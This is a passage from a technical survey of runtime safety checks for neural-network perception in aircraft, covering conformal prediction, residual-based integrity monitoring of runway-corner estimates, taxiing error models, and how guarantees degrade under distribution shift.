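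Another remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group of conditions, such as steady and gusty wind. The guarantee then applies to each group, but only on average within it, so it may still fail in the strongest gusts. Each group also needs enough data. Only about ten of 1,000 recorded approaches would be gusty. A 95% bound needs at least 19, and with ten, the coverage of a 90% bound would have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. To have at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence, engineers would need 29 gusty approaches, or about 2,900 randomly recorded approaches in total.

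Engineers can collect more flights for a group than would occur naturally, by simulating gusty approaches or waiting for windy days, as long as the gusts resemble those the aircraft will meet. They need to define the groups by something the aircraft can measure in flight, such as the variation in its airspeed over the last minute, so that its computer can select the right threshold.

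## Detecting faulty position estimates from cameras

An aircraft can use a separate threshold in gusts because its sensors measure them, but it has no equally simple way to measure the conditions that affect its camera images. Many vision networks therefore output an uncertainty with each position estimate. Engineers can calibrate this uncertainty on images like the training data, but the calibration may not hold on other images. A network trained only on dry runways in daylight might place a corner of a wet runway 40 pixels from its true position and still give a likely error of 1 pixel, because the same learned features produce both numbers. Checking the estimate requires information from outside the network, such as the known dimensions of the runway during a landing approach.

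### Estimating the corners of a runway

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a landing system with such a check, developed at Stanford University and Airbus. Its network takes a 224-by-224-pixel image and estimates the positions of the runway's four corners. For each corner, it assigns a weight to every cell of a coarse grid and takes the weighted average of the cells' positions. If two neighbouring cells have weights of 70% and 30%, the estimate lies 30% of the way from the first to the second, so it can be more precise than the grid.

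The network also outputs a standard deviation for each corner's horizontal and vertical position. Training minimises a penalty that depends on both the error e and the standard deviation σ. For one coordinate, its usual form is

e² / (2σ²) + ln σ

If errors are typically 1 pixel, the penalty is about 1.31 for a σ of 0.5, 0.82 for a σ of 2, and 0.5 for a σ of 1. Training therefore pushes the standard deviations towards the typical size of the errors. The formula printed in the paper gives the logarithm twice this weight, which would make the standard deviations about 30% too small, though the doubled weight may be a misprint.

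Valentin and colleagues took 10,093 training images and 1,261 validation images from a dataset with varied runways, lighting, distances and approach angles. Three versions of the network had average errors of 0.50 to 0.80 pixels on the validation images. With a more conventional final stage, the same three had average errors of 1.46 to 10.59 pixels.

These are pixels of the small image. The originals were about 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, and the researchers halved the resolution until the runway fit. After two halvings, an error of 0.8 pixels corresponds to 3.2 pixels in the original. They also cropped every image to contain the whole runway. This cropping replaced a separate runway detector, so the results do not cover failures to find the runway.

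The stated standard deviations were slightly too small. Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing each by about 20% to fully calibrate the network on the validation images. Without this correction, about 90% of errors would fall within two stated standard deviations, instead of the expected 95%. The paper describes the validation images as a random part of the dataset. A random split can put pictures of the same runway in both the training and validation sets, in which case good calibration on the validation images would be weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar runways.

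A calibrated network's predictions can also be too vague to use. Valentin and colleagues measure sharpness, the narrowness of the predicted distributions, by the standard deviations of those distributions. A network with typical errors of 10 pixels could be calibrated if it gave every corner a standard deviation of 10 pixels, but its estimates would be less useful than those of a calibrated network with a standard deviation of 1 pixel. The standard deviations in this system were typically about 1 pixel.

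### Testing whether the corners fit together

The check comes from satellite navigation. A receiver has to calculate four unknowns, its position in three dimensions and the error of its clock. If it has signals from more than four satellites, it can test whether all of them agree with a single position. This method is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). Valentin and colleagues adapt it to the corners of a runway:

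1. The network estimates the four corners and their standard deviations.
2. The computer finds the pose, the aircraft's position and orientation, that best fits these estimates. Corners with larger standard deviations count for less.
3. Using this pose and the runway's known coordinates, the computer calculates where the corners should appear in the image.
4. It subtracts these positions from the network's estimates. The differences are called residuals.

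The computer then divides each residual by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up to get a single number, S. Four corners have eight coordinates, and a pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation. The fit uses up six of the eight coordinates, which leaves two degrees of freedom for the check. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves with the stated standard deviations, S has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and

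Pr(S > s) = e^(−s/2)

For a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per image, the threshold is −2 ln 0.001, or about 13.8, and the computer rejects the image if S is larger. Over an approach with 400 images, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 33% if the images were independent. A rate of 1 in 100,000 would reduce this to 0.4% but raise the threshold to 23, so the check would miss more faults.

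The algorithm printed in the paper does not match the paper's text, which describes rejecting large values of S. The algorithm calculates the height of the chi-squared curve at S and rejects the image if the height is above a threshold. With two degrees of freedom, the curve is highest at zero, so this rule would reject the images that fit best. The *Integrity Check* documentation for RunwayLib, the researchers' software, matches the text, since it describes a low probability of such a large S as a sign of inconsistent measurements.

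The false-alarm rate depends on the network's calibration. If the true errors are 20% larger than stated, S is 44% larger on average, and the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 13.8 rises from 0.1% to about 0.8%. If the stated standard deviations are too large, S is too small and the check misses more faults. Valentin and colleagues prefer slightly large standard deviations, partly because they expect these to keep the check sensitive, but larger standard deviations make it less sensitive.

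In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. A simplified calculation shows how the check can detect this. Suppose the aircraft is 1,000 metres from the near end of a 3,000-metre runway, and the near end appears 368 pixels wide. The far end is four times as far away, so it should appear 92 pixels wide. If the network places the far end 184 metres too close, it will appear about 96 pixels wide. No realistic pose would produce widths of both 368 and 96 pixels, so the fit leaves residuals of about 2 pixels at each far corner.

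If the standard deviations are 1 pixel, S averages about 12 in this example, and with a threshold of 13.8 the check would miss more than half of such mistakes. On a runway 1,000 metres long, the same mistake would change the apparent width of the far end by 19 pixels and be easy to detect.

Valentin and colleagues artificially added the 184-metre error to all their validation cases. Without the error, S closely followed the chi-squared distribution. With it, the values of S were clearly separate from the normal ones. This is good evidence that the check can work on such images, but the experiment covered only one kind and size of error. The researchers did not fly the system, although the networks processed 30 to 60 images a second on an ordinary laptop. They call for further tests on real-world images.

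### Errors that fit a wrong pose

The check cannot detect an error that moves all the corners consistently. In the 3,000-metre example, suppose the network places the near corners 37 pixels too far to one side and the far corners 9 pixels too far to the same side. This is almost exactly what the camera would see from 5 metres to the side of its true position. The computer would calculate that wrong position, and S would stay small. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their check becomes less effective as the errors at different corners become more correlated, and cannot detect a fault if the errors are perfectly correlated.

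Such an error could occur if the network found a parallel runway of the same size. The four corners would fit together perfectly, but the aircraft would be lined up with the wrong runway. A camera that had turned slightly on its mounting would also move all the corners together.

Other sensors can reveal some of these errors. Inside GNSS's *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications* describes a navigation system that combines runway images with satellite positions, motion sensors and a barometric altimeter. A satellite position accurate to 2 metres could reveal a 5-metre error in the camera's estimate. This check is lost when the satellite signal is unavailable, and such outages are one of the main reasons for landing by camera.

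In a follow-up from the same research group, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculate how large an undetected error could be. A protection level is an upper limit on the error in one part of the pose. The probability of an undetected error above this limit must stay within a set risk. If the protection level is greater than the largest error the operation can tolerate, the aircraft must rely on other instruments. The calculation has the form

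protection level = gλ + kσ

Here g is the largest pose error a fault can cause for each unit of residual, and λ is the largest residual from a fault that the check would miss with more than the permitted probability. In the second term, which allows for ordinary noise, σ is the standard deviation of the calculated pose and k depends on the permitted risk. A fault that changes the pose a lot but leaves small residuals has a large g, so it determines the protection level.

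Bruvik and colleagues calculated protection levels for a simulated runway 3,000 metres long and 50 metres wide. They assumed a standard deviation of 1 pixel, a permitted risk of 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault at each corner. At 2 kilometres from the runway, the protection level was over 700 metres along the direction of approach and between 24 and 52 metres for sideways position and height. These levels are far too large for a property that requires the wheels to stay within 5 metres of the centreline.

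If other sensors supply the aircraft's orientation, the computer has only three unknowns to calculate. At 2 kilometres, the protection level then falls to about 2.5 metres sideways and about 6 metres for height. But the calculation treats the supplied orientation as exact, so an error in it could make these figures too low. Using more reference points also lowers the protection level. At 1 kilometre from the runway, the level along the approach fell from more than 400 metres with four points to about 32 metres with 20.

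When a full pose is calculated from four corners, the protection levels allow for a fault in only one corner, because the other three provide exactly the six coordinates a pose needs. If the network misidentifies the far end of the runway, two corners are wrong at once. The protection levels do not cover this error, although the residual check may still detect it. Bruvik and colleagues assume that corners fail independently, which means faults in two corners would occur in only about 6 in 100 million images. If the network instead misidentified the far end in 1 image in 10,000, the check would have to catch at least 90% of these cases to keep the risk within 1 in 100,000. The researchers have no measured fault rates for the corners and leave this to future work. Their results come from simulated geometry and noise, not real images.

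### Following a centreline on the ground

Residuals are not available for every vision function. A network used to follow the centreline of a runway or taxiway typically outputs two numbers, the aircraft's sideways distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. These are also the two unknowns, so there are no extra measurements to compare, and engineers have to look for other signs of a fault.

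In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann search for the conditions in which such a network fails. They use SYSAI, a NASA program that runs simulations and builds a statistical model of the results. Each run in the X-Plane flight simulator takes about three minutes, so SYSAI selects the runs that will add most to the model, such as those near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour.

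The network was trained only on images taken at 9 a.m. It worked well in the morning and better around noon, but its success rate dropped after 2 p.m., when the aircraft's own shadow fell across the runway ahead of the camera. He and Schumann therefore added a rule to the runtime monitor that allows the system to operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. This still permits half an hour of operation after performance began to fall. Time of day is also only a rough substitute for the shadow's position, which depends on the season, cloud and runway direction.

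They also simulated dirt on the lens. One network performed better overall but failed if dirt covered certain parts of the image, while a second was less accurate but less sensitive to dirt. When the monitor detects dirt in one of the critical areas, it switches to the second network. Other rules check the brightness and sharpness of the image, and whether the network's output jumps or stays exactly constant for too long. A steady position error could pass all these checks, as with the altimeter that always read too low. The results, all from simulation, show that a monitor can check for known causes of failure without measuring the network's error directly.

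### Replacing the network with a table of errors

A position error does not necessarily take an aircraft off the taxiway, because the controller may correct the effect of one bad image when it receives the next. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculate the combined effect of these errors and corrections for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that follows taxiway centrelines. They replace the camera and network with tables of how often the network confuses one position or heading with another. The heading table comes from 11,108 images supplied by Boeing.

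| True heading | Network gives "straight" | Network gives "left" | Network gives "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A second table covers five ranges of sideways position. Păsăreanu and colleagues combine both tables with a controller and a simple model of the aircraft's movement to form a Markov model. A probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance that the aircraft moves more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

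For an aircraft on the centreline and heading straight, the published probabilities imply that the controller's first step has a 61% chance of being to continue straight, a 27% chance of being a right turn and a 12% chance of being a left turn. Most of the unnecessary right turns occur because the network classifies a straight heading as "left". After the turn, the aircraft is in a new state, so the model checker uses another row of each table.

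The same study adds a guard that rejects an image if the values inside the network match patterns associated with large errors. The guard accepted 82.1% of images, and the network gave the correct heading for 76% of these, compared with 70% of all images. After a rejection, the system takes another image, and it stops the aircraft if too many images in a row are rejected. In the model, the guard reduced the probability of leaving the taxiway and rarely stopped the aircraft.

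However, the model draws an independent error for each image. The network has a 30.4% chance of giving "left" for a straight heading, so under the model it would make this mistake three times in a row only 2.8% of the time. If a shadow causes the mistake and stays in view, the chance could be close to 30%. Persistent shadows would also make the guard reject many images in a row, so the system would stop more often than the model predicts.

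The entries in the table are estimates too. The network never gave "right" for a left heading in 2,101 images, but by the 3/n rule the true rate could be as high as 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the number of images behind each entry to calculate confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but left out transitions that never occurred in the data. They could do this for only four steps within a two-hour limit, whereas calculating 30 steps without the intervals took less than 0.1 seconds. They also assume that the images represent operating conditions and that those conditions do not change.

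### Separate tables for light and dark

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided TaxiNet's images into bright and dark ones and made a separate table for each group. The network gave the correct heading in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. The next table gives the highest calculated probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline over 40 steps, if it has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and heading straight.

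| Lighting | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Chosen at random for each step | 30.7% |

The last row shows the probability when all the images are combined in one table. It is about ten times too high for an aircraft in bright light and well below the 55.1% for one in the dark. Using separate tables therefore accounts for lighting, which is one persistent cause of error. This approach still assumes that images are independent within each kind of lighting, so it does not account for a shadow or a patch of dirt that remains in view.

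Watson and colleagues also provide a bound for cases in which nobody knows the order of the lighting in advance. Suppose the aircraft's possible positions satisfy some condition at the start of every 20-step period, and still satisfy it at the end unless an error has occurred. If the chance of an error is at most ε in each period, whatever the lighting, the chance over k periods is at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k

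For an ε of 5%, the limit over ten periods is about 40%. This is usually higher than the true probability, but it holds for every order of bright and dark periods. The calculations take the network's errors from recorded images and use simplified computer models of the aircraft's movement and controller.

### Proofs without independent errors

Engineers can avoid assuming that errors are independent by proving safety for every image within a fixed range of conditions. Perception contracts do this by setting a limit on the position error. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) instead uses an image generator, as in the taxiing problem from the verification competition, but adds physical quantities such as lighting to its inputs. Each quantity can take any value in its range at every step. A proof therefore covers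 both a shadow that stays in view and one that appears and disappears, provided the generator can produce them.

Akinwande and colleagues trained their generator on simulated camera images. It reproduced unseen images of a taxiing aircraft more accurately than an earlier generator, but they did not use it to prove that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. They tested their proof method on a simulated braking task. With the new generator and colour images, the method could determine for just over 80% of the possible starting conditions whether the vehicle was safe.

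## What remains of a guarantee when conditions change

An image generator, a table of camera errors and a conformal threshold all reflect the conditions that produced their data. In other conditions, an aircraft's computer can do every calculation correctly and still report the wrong risk.

### How a correct calculation can mislead

The table gives an example of each main source of error, and what happens if engineers simply collect more data in the same way.

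| Source of error | Example | Effect of more data of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameters | A computer estimates the message rate from only a few messages | The estimate improves |
| Wrong model structure | A model treats an aircraft that has just started to drift like one that has drifted for several seconds | The estimate settles on a misleading average |
| Simulation that differs from flight | Simulated gusts are smoother than real ones near trees | Extra runs repeat the mistake |
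| Conditions absent from the data | No recorded approach has a wet runway | The wet runway is still missing |
| Dependence over time | A shadow spoils 50 images in a row | Thousands of images may amount to only a few separate cases |
| The aircraft's own actions | Other pilots react to a new avoidance manoeuvre | The data still describe reactions to the old one |

The conformal prediction guarantee still holds when the model's parameters or structure are wrong, because the method ranks the errors the model made. A poor model produces a higher threshold. The other problems in the table can break exchangeability, and the ranking argument then fails.

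The gap between simulation and reality is especially hard to notice. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) concerns networks that estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation from images. Engineers have reliable labels only for synthetic images, so they must use those to set the threshold. The network makes larger errors on real images, so the threshold is too small unless the network's stated confidence falls to match. The paper calls this failure silent because the error regions still look plausible in size and shape. Aircraft developers can at least label real images by flying test approaches with precise satellite positioning, but those labels cover only the conditions of the test flights.

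In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a person watched simulated quadcopter flights and stopped each one when the quadcopter seemed to become unsafe. The researchers used these judgements to set a warning cutoff for the quadcopter's score, and changed the flight planner to keep the score on the safe side. The score never crossed the cutoff in simulation with this planner, but it occasionally did in 30 real flights, five on each of six routes. The researchers suggest errors in the estimated state and in low-level flight control as possible causes.

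Some conditions are absent from the data because no sensor can detect them. *SCORE* (2026), a paper on drones in enclosed spaces with poor visibility, claims coverage only for obstacles that are in range, in view and not hidden behind something else. It attributes this restriction to the conformal theorem, which cannot bound the error for an obstacle the drone never perceives.

When samples from the same flight depend on one another, a dataset contains less information than its size suggests. *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026) sets bounds on position error using 481 samples from only seven runs. The researchers acknowledge that samples from one run are not independent, and that the controller and flight conditions later changed. To weaken the dependence, they kept a random 10% of each run's samples, so that those remaining were further apart in time. On one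 further flight, bounds of 8 to 12 centimetres held for 716 of 790 samples, or 90.6%, against a target of 90%. This result is encouraging, but the percentage would be the same if all 74 misses had occurred in one stretch just before contact.

A bound can stop holding because the aircraft acts on it. For example, a drone might predict the paths of other aircraft, with a 95% bound of 20 metres on the error, based on past flights. If its planner uses this bound to pass closer to them than before, their pilots turn away more sharply, the errors grow and the bound is now too small. If engineers recalibrate it to 35 metres, the drone keeps further away and the pilots' reactions change again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) addresses this problem by updating the planner repeatedly, with conformal bounds that allow for the change in reactions. The simulated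 pilot in the flight-test monitor never reacts, so Feldman and colleagues suggest adding models of pilots who do.

### How much the miss rate can rise

For a fixed threshold, engineers can limit the damage if they know how different the new conditions are. The total-variation distance between two probability distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event A:

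TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. One possible event is that the score exceeds the threshold, so

new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + TV

If the old miss rate is 5% and the distance is 0.10, the new miss rate can be at most 15%. Suppose 70% of the camera's past position errors were below 2 metres, 25% were between 2 and 3 metres, and 5% were above the 3-metre threshold. In new conditions, the shares are 60%, 27% and 13%. If these ranges are the only possible outcomes, the distance is 0.10, and the miss rate has risen to 13%. It would have reached 15% if all 10 percentage points lost from the lowest range had moved above the threshold.

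The distance between the scores matters here, and it can be much smaller than the distance between whole flights. For example, a change in the colour of the grass beside a runway could alter every image but leave the position errors unchanged. Calculating a score from a flight can never increase the distance, and Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) use this fact in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*. (This is a different team from the one that simulated the underwater vehicle.)

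Total variation also doesn't account for the physical size of a change. In one of the team's simulations, a robot arm picks up a box that starts anywhere in a 20-centimetre square. The researchers then move the square by 1 centimetre along both axes. The old and new squares share about 90% of their area, so the total variation distance between the two distributions of starting positions is almost 0.10. A move of 20 centimetres would raise it to 1, even if the arm picked up the box equally well from every position.

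*Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model* (2026) summarises a version of the bound for dependent data. The loss of coverage depends on how much the distribution of the whole dataset would change if the new case were swapped with each past case in turn. If no swap changes the distribution, the usual guarantee applies in full. During a steady change, such as a lens gradually icing over, swapping the latest measurement with a much earlier one would change that distribution a lot.

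### Why a few seconds of flight are not enough

An aircraft cannot calculate the distance during its approach, because each approach provides only one touchdown prediction score, and that score is not available until the aircraft lands. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate in new conditions is below 15%, engineers would need 19 independent approaches without a miss.

Total variation covers every possible event, not only the one in that test, and estimating it needs more data. Two sets of precisely measured errors will almost never share a value, so comparing them directly would give a distance of 1 even if both sets came from the same conditions. Researchers therefore smooth the data first, and the estimated distance depends partly on how much they smooth. Zhao and colleagues used 800 simulated trajectories from each set of conditions to estimate the distance for the robot arm.

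For very rare failures, even a tiny distance raises the bound too much. Suppose a threshold has a miss rate of one in a billion, and conditions then change so that one approach in 1,000 is unlike any in the data. The distance could be 0.001, which raises the bound on the miss rate to about 0.1%, a million times the original figure. To keep the bound below two in a billion, engineers would have to show that the distance is less than one in a billion, which would again take billions of approaches.

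### Reweighting past approaches

If engineers know how the mixture of conditions has changed, they can give more weight to the past approaches that resemble the new ones. The weight of each is

w = share of its conditions in the new mixture / share in the old mixture

Suppose 900 of 1,000 recorded approaches were in steady wind and 100 in gusts, but the aircraft now flies to an airport where half of all approaches are gusty. A 3-metre bound held in 98% of the steady approaches and 68% of the gusty ones, or 95% overall. In the new mixture, its coverage falls to 83%. To match that mixture, engineers give each steady approach a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each gusty approach a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. If a 5-metre bound held in 99.5% of the steady approaches and 90.5% of the gusty ones, its weighted coverage is 95%, so they would use that bound instead.

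*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) states that this method assumes the weights are correct and the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. In the example, gusts may become more common, but they must affect the camera as they did before. If the camera's mounting has worked loose, earlier approaches in gusts are a poor guide to new ones, whatever weight they receive.

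Reweighting also makes the data less informative, because it gives a few approaches much of the influence. By a standard measure, (Σw)²/Σw², the 1,000 weighted approaches are as informative as about 360 unweighted ones. The new approach also has a weight, just as it had a place in the original ranking. With only 18 steady and two gusty approaches on record, a new gusty one would have 20% of the total weight, so no finite threshold could guarantee a miss rate of 5%. With no gusty approaches on record, reweighting could not be used at all.

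A monitor may maintain its coverage by giving less specific answers. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) compares ordinary and weighted conformal prediction on three sets of trajectories. For each trajectory, the program can return one of two labels, both, or neither. A program that always returned both would have perfect coverage but be useless, so the paper also measures the average number of labels returned.

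### Allowing for a range of changes

Engineers who do not know how conditions will change can instead choose the largest change they want to allow for. Robust conformal prediction sets a threshold that works for every distribution within a given distance d of the calibration data. For total variation, the method of Zhao and colleagues amounts to choosing a higher rank:

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε + d)⌉

where N is the number of past cases and ε is the permitted miss rate.

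They illustrate this with one simulated F-16 flight path, to which they add random noise. The noise in the aircraft's height has a standard deviation of 3 feet in the 2,000 calibration flights and 3.5 feet in the test flights. The permitted miss rate is 20% and d is 0.142, so the correction for changed conditions raises the threshold from the 1,601st smallest score to the 1,885th. They repeated the experiment 50 times, and of these two thresholds, only the corrected one achieved the intended 80% coverage. Two other methods, which are more cautious and bound parts of the property separately, achieved 80% even without the correction.

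The higher rank needs more data. For a 5% miss rate, a d of 0.03 raises the minimum number of past flights from 19 to 49, and a d of 0.04 raises it to 99. If d reaches 0.05, the threshold becomes infinite. The method therefore offers no protection in the earlier example, where a distance of 0.10 could raise the miss rate from 5% to 15%. A target of one in a billion would require a d smaller than one in a billion.

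The distance d is also largely a matter of judgement. In the experiments, the researchers estimated it from hundreds of trajectories in the new conditions, but an engineer with 800 such trajectories could use them to set an ordinary threshold without the robust method. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, acknowledge that the distance is often not known exactly and treat it as a setting that makes the monitor more cautious. They tested the method on simulated drone swarms flying between 14 obstacles and reduced the reference speed from 6 to 5.9, a small change compared with a new airport or a damaged sensor. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies robust thresholds to planning, with a single bound that covers all time steps, predictions and other agents.

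Another option is to measure the gap between a simulator and the real system in physical units. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calculates a limit on the average difference between their next states, for every state and control input. Each variable has its own limit, and the chances of error add up. With twelve variables and a 0.5% chance that each limit is wrong, all twelve hold with at least 94% confidence. A proof could treat the limit as an extra disturbance, but it would still have to allow separately for individual gusts, because the limit applies only to the average difference.

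### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

An out-of-distribution detector checks whether current inputs resemble the calibration data, so that the aircraft can stop relying on a bound that may no longer apply. The stall monitor's distance test is a simple example. For images, engineers usually compare values computed inside the network instead of individual pixels. They can set the cutoff by ranking the calibration inputs by how unusual they are. If there are 999 and the detector rejects only inputs more unusual than all of them, it will reject about 1 in 1,000 inputs that resemble the calibration data.

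Total variation distance limits how well any detector can distinguish new images from old ones using a single image. If the distance is 0.10, a detector that rejects 5% of the old images can reject at most 15% of the new ones. A longer series of images gives more evidence, but images taken within the same few seconds give less than the same number of independent images would.

An unusual input is not necessarily dangerous. Different-coloured grass might trigger the detector without affecting the position estimate, while a parallel runway of the same size would look familiar and produce a large error. Counting how often the bound itself fails is a more direct test. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) studies this kind of continuous check.

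Such a check can work like a series of bets against the claim that the miss rate is at most 5%. The monitor starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it by 2.9 after each miss and by 0.9 after each success. If the claim is true, the total does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If every prediction starts to miss, the total passes 100 after five cases. If the miss rate rises only to 15%, this takes about 66 cases on average. Those cases could take a few minutes if the aircraft can check a prediction every few seconds, but a touchdown prediction would need about 66 landings.

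### Adjusting the threshold in flight

Adaptive conformal inference responds to misses by changing the threshold. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the method for predictions whose outcomes become known one after another. The computer keeps a working level α_t, which starts at the target miss rate α. After each prediction, it applies the rule

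α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. The next threshold is the score that a share 1 − α_(t+1) of past scores do not exceed. A miss lowers the working level and so raises the threshold. The table follows six predictions with a target of 10% and a step size of 0.05.

| Step | Working level | Share of past scores within the threshold | Result | Next level |
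|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 90.0% | Success | 10.5% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 89.5% | Success | 11.0% |
| 3 | 11.0% | 89.0% | Miss | 6.5% |
| 4 | 6.5% | 93.5% | Miss | 2.0% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 98.0% | Miss | −2.5% |
| 6 | −2.5% | No limit | Success | −2.0% |

When the level is below zero, the threshold is infinite, so a miss is impossible but the monitor has to warn continuously. In this example, it would warn until step 12, when the level rises above zero again.

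The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about how conditions change. Over T predictions,

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows, but slowly. In their experiments, Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005. With a target of 10%, the right-hand side is then 181/T. For the 400 images of a landing approach, the theorem guarantees only that the share of misses is at most about 55%. Bringing this limit within one percentage point of the target takes 18,100 predictions, or half an hour at ten a second. A step size of 0.05 reduces the limit for 400 images to about 15%, but the threshold fluctuates more and becomes infinite more often.

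Misses can also come in bursts. With the smaller step size, the computer could miss 23 times in a row, or for 2.3 seconds at ten predictions a second, before the threshold became infinite. The burst could be longer after a quiet period. The rule raises the share of misses when it is below 10% and lowers it when it is above, so in calm air the working level keeps rising until about one prediction in ten exceeds the threshold. The threshold is therefore at its lowest when a gust arrives.

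Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices and on vote counts from the 2020 US presidential election. When they ordered about 3,000 counties by time zone, a fixed threshold fell well short of 90% coverage whenever the zone changed. The adaptive threshold stayed close to 90%, measured over 300 counties at a time. This is good evidence that it can follow a real change, but a group of 300 could still reach 90% with 20 misses in a row.

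The computer also has to check whether each prediction was right. It can do this almost immediately when predicting the aircraft's height a tenth of a second ahead. Checking a prediction of a camera's position error requires a second accurate position, which may not be available when the aircraft is landing by camera. If a warning makes the aircraft abandon a manoeuvre, nobody learns whether the manoeuvre would have been unsafe.

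Wind is easier to learn from because its effect soon shows in the aircraft's motion. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) estimates disturbances from a rolling window of recorded motion and gives a long-run guarantee without assuming the data are exchangeable. In simulation, a quadcopter used the resulting bounds to stay safe in changing wind, even when its learned model described the motion poorly.

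*Neural Barriers* (2026) reports experiments with a real 38-gram quadcopter that flew among obstacles in a fan-driven wind of 7.62 metres per second. Its controller set a 90% conformal bound from at most 120 recent samples, about one second of flight, and updated it ten times a second. This is a simpler form of adaptation, since old samples just drop out. With the usual ranking, the threshold is the 109th smallest of 120 scores, so at least 12 samples from a new, stronger wind must arrive before the threshold reflects it. That takes 0.1 seconds, plus up to another 0.1 seconds until the next update. A drawback of the short window is that all 120 samples may describe the same gust. In the laboratory, a motion-capture system measured the quadcopter's position 120 times a second, and an aircraft outdoors would need another source of equally prompt feedback.

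### Giving severe misses more weight

Ordinary adaptive conformal inference makes the same adjustment whether an aircraft leaves its corridor by a centimetre or by 20 metres. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, replace err_t in the update rule with

err_t × (1 + βc)

where c is the cost of a safety violation, from 0 to 1, and β determines how strongly the method responds to it. With a target of 10%, a step size of 0.01 and a β of 100, a harmless miss lowers the working level by 0.9 percentage points. A miss with a cost of 0.2 lowers it by 20.9 points. From a starting level of 10%, the threshold would rise to its maximum after that single miss and stay there for about 109 successful predictions.

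A controller uses the threshold as a safety margin when it chooses its next action. Wu and colleagues prove that the long-run share of steps with a violation is then at most α, and that the average cost is at most α/β. Their proof assumes that the prediction errors have a known limit and that the controller can always find an action with the required margin. They suggest emergency braking or hovering as recovery actions, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't do either in flight.

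They tested the method on four simulated systems, none of them an aircraft, whose behaviour changed over time. They chose goals that conflicted with safety. In one system, a car in a valley was rewarded for moving as fast as possible but had to stay within limits on speed and position. The table shows results over 10,000 steps, with costs and task scores in thousandths.

| Method | Target, α | Steps with a violation | Average cost | Task score (lower is better) |
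|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 23.37% | 20.81 | −2.17 |
| Ordinary | 10% | 5.98% | 3.76 | −2.06 |
| Ordinary | 1% | 0.89% | 0.23 | −1.94 |
| Cost-aware | 50% | 4.85% | 4.10 | −2.02 |
| Cost-aware | 10% | 1.53% | 0.79 | −1.91 |
| Cost-aware | 1% | 0.30% | 0.07 | −1.88 |

At each target, the cost-aware method had fewer and less costly violations but a slightly worse task score. The average costs were also below the theoretical limit of α/β. But part of the method's advantage comes from its being stricter at the same setting. The ordinary method at a 1% target did better on all three measures than the cost-aware method at 10%. Each row comes from a single random seed, although Wu and colleagues ran ten for their main comparison at 10%.

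Another of their simulations, of an oscillating system, gives clearer evidence that responding to severity helps. After the system's behaviour changed, the cost-aware method recovered after one violation, while the ordinary method had ten violations in the same period. This is a single example, with a target of 50%.

### When one miss can end the flight

An adaptive method corrects itself after a miss, which doesn't help if the miss causes a crash. A guarantee of 1% misses in the long run allows 99 safe landings followed by an accident. An adaptive method also can't practically meet a target of one miss in a billion. After one miss, the working level would need about a billion successes to return to zero. At ten predictions a second, that would take more than three years, and the monitor would warn the whole time.

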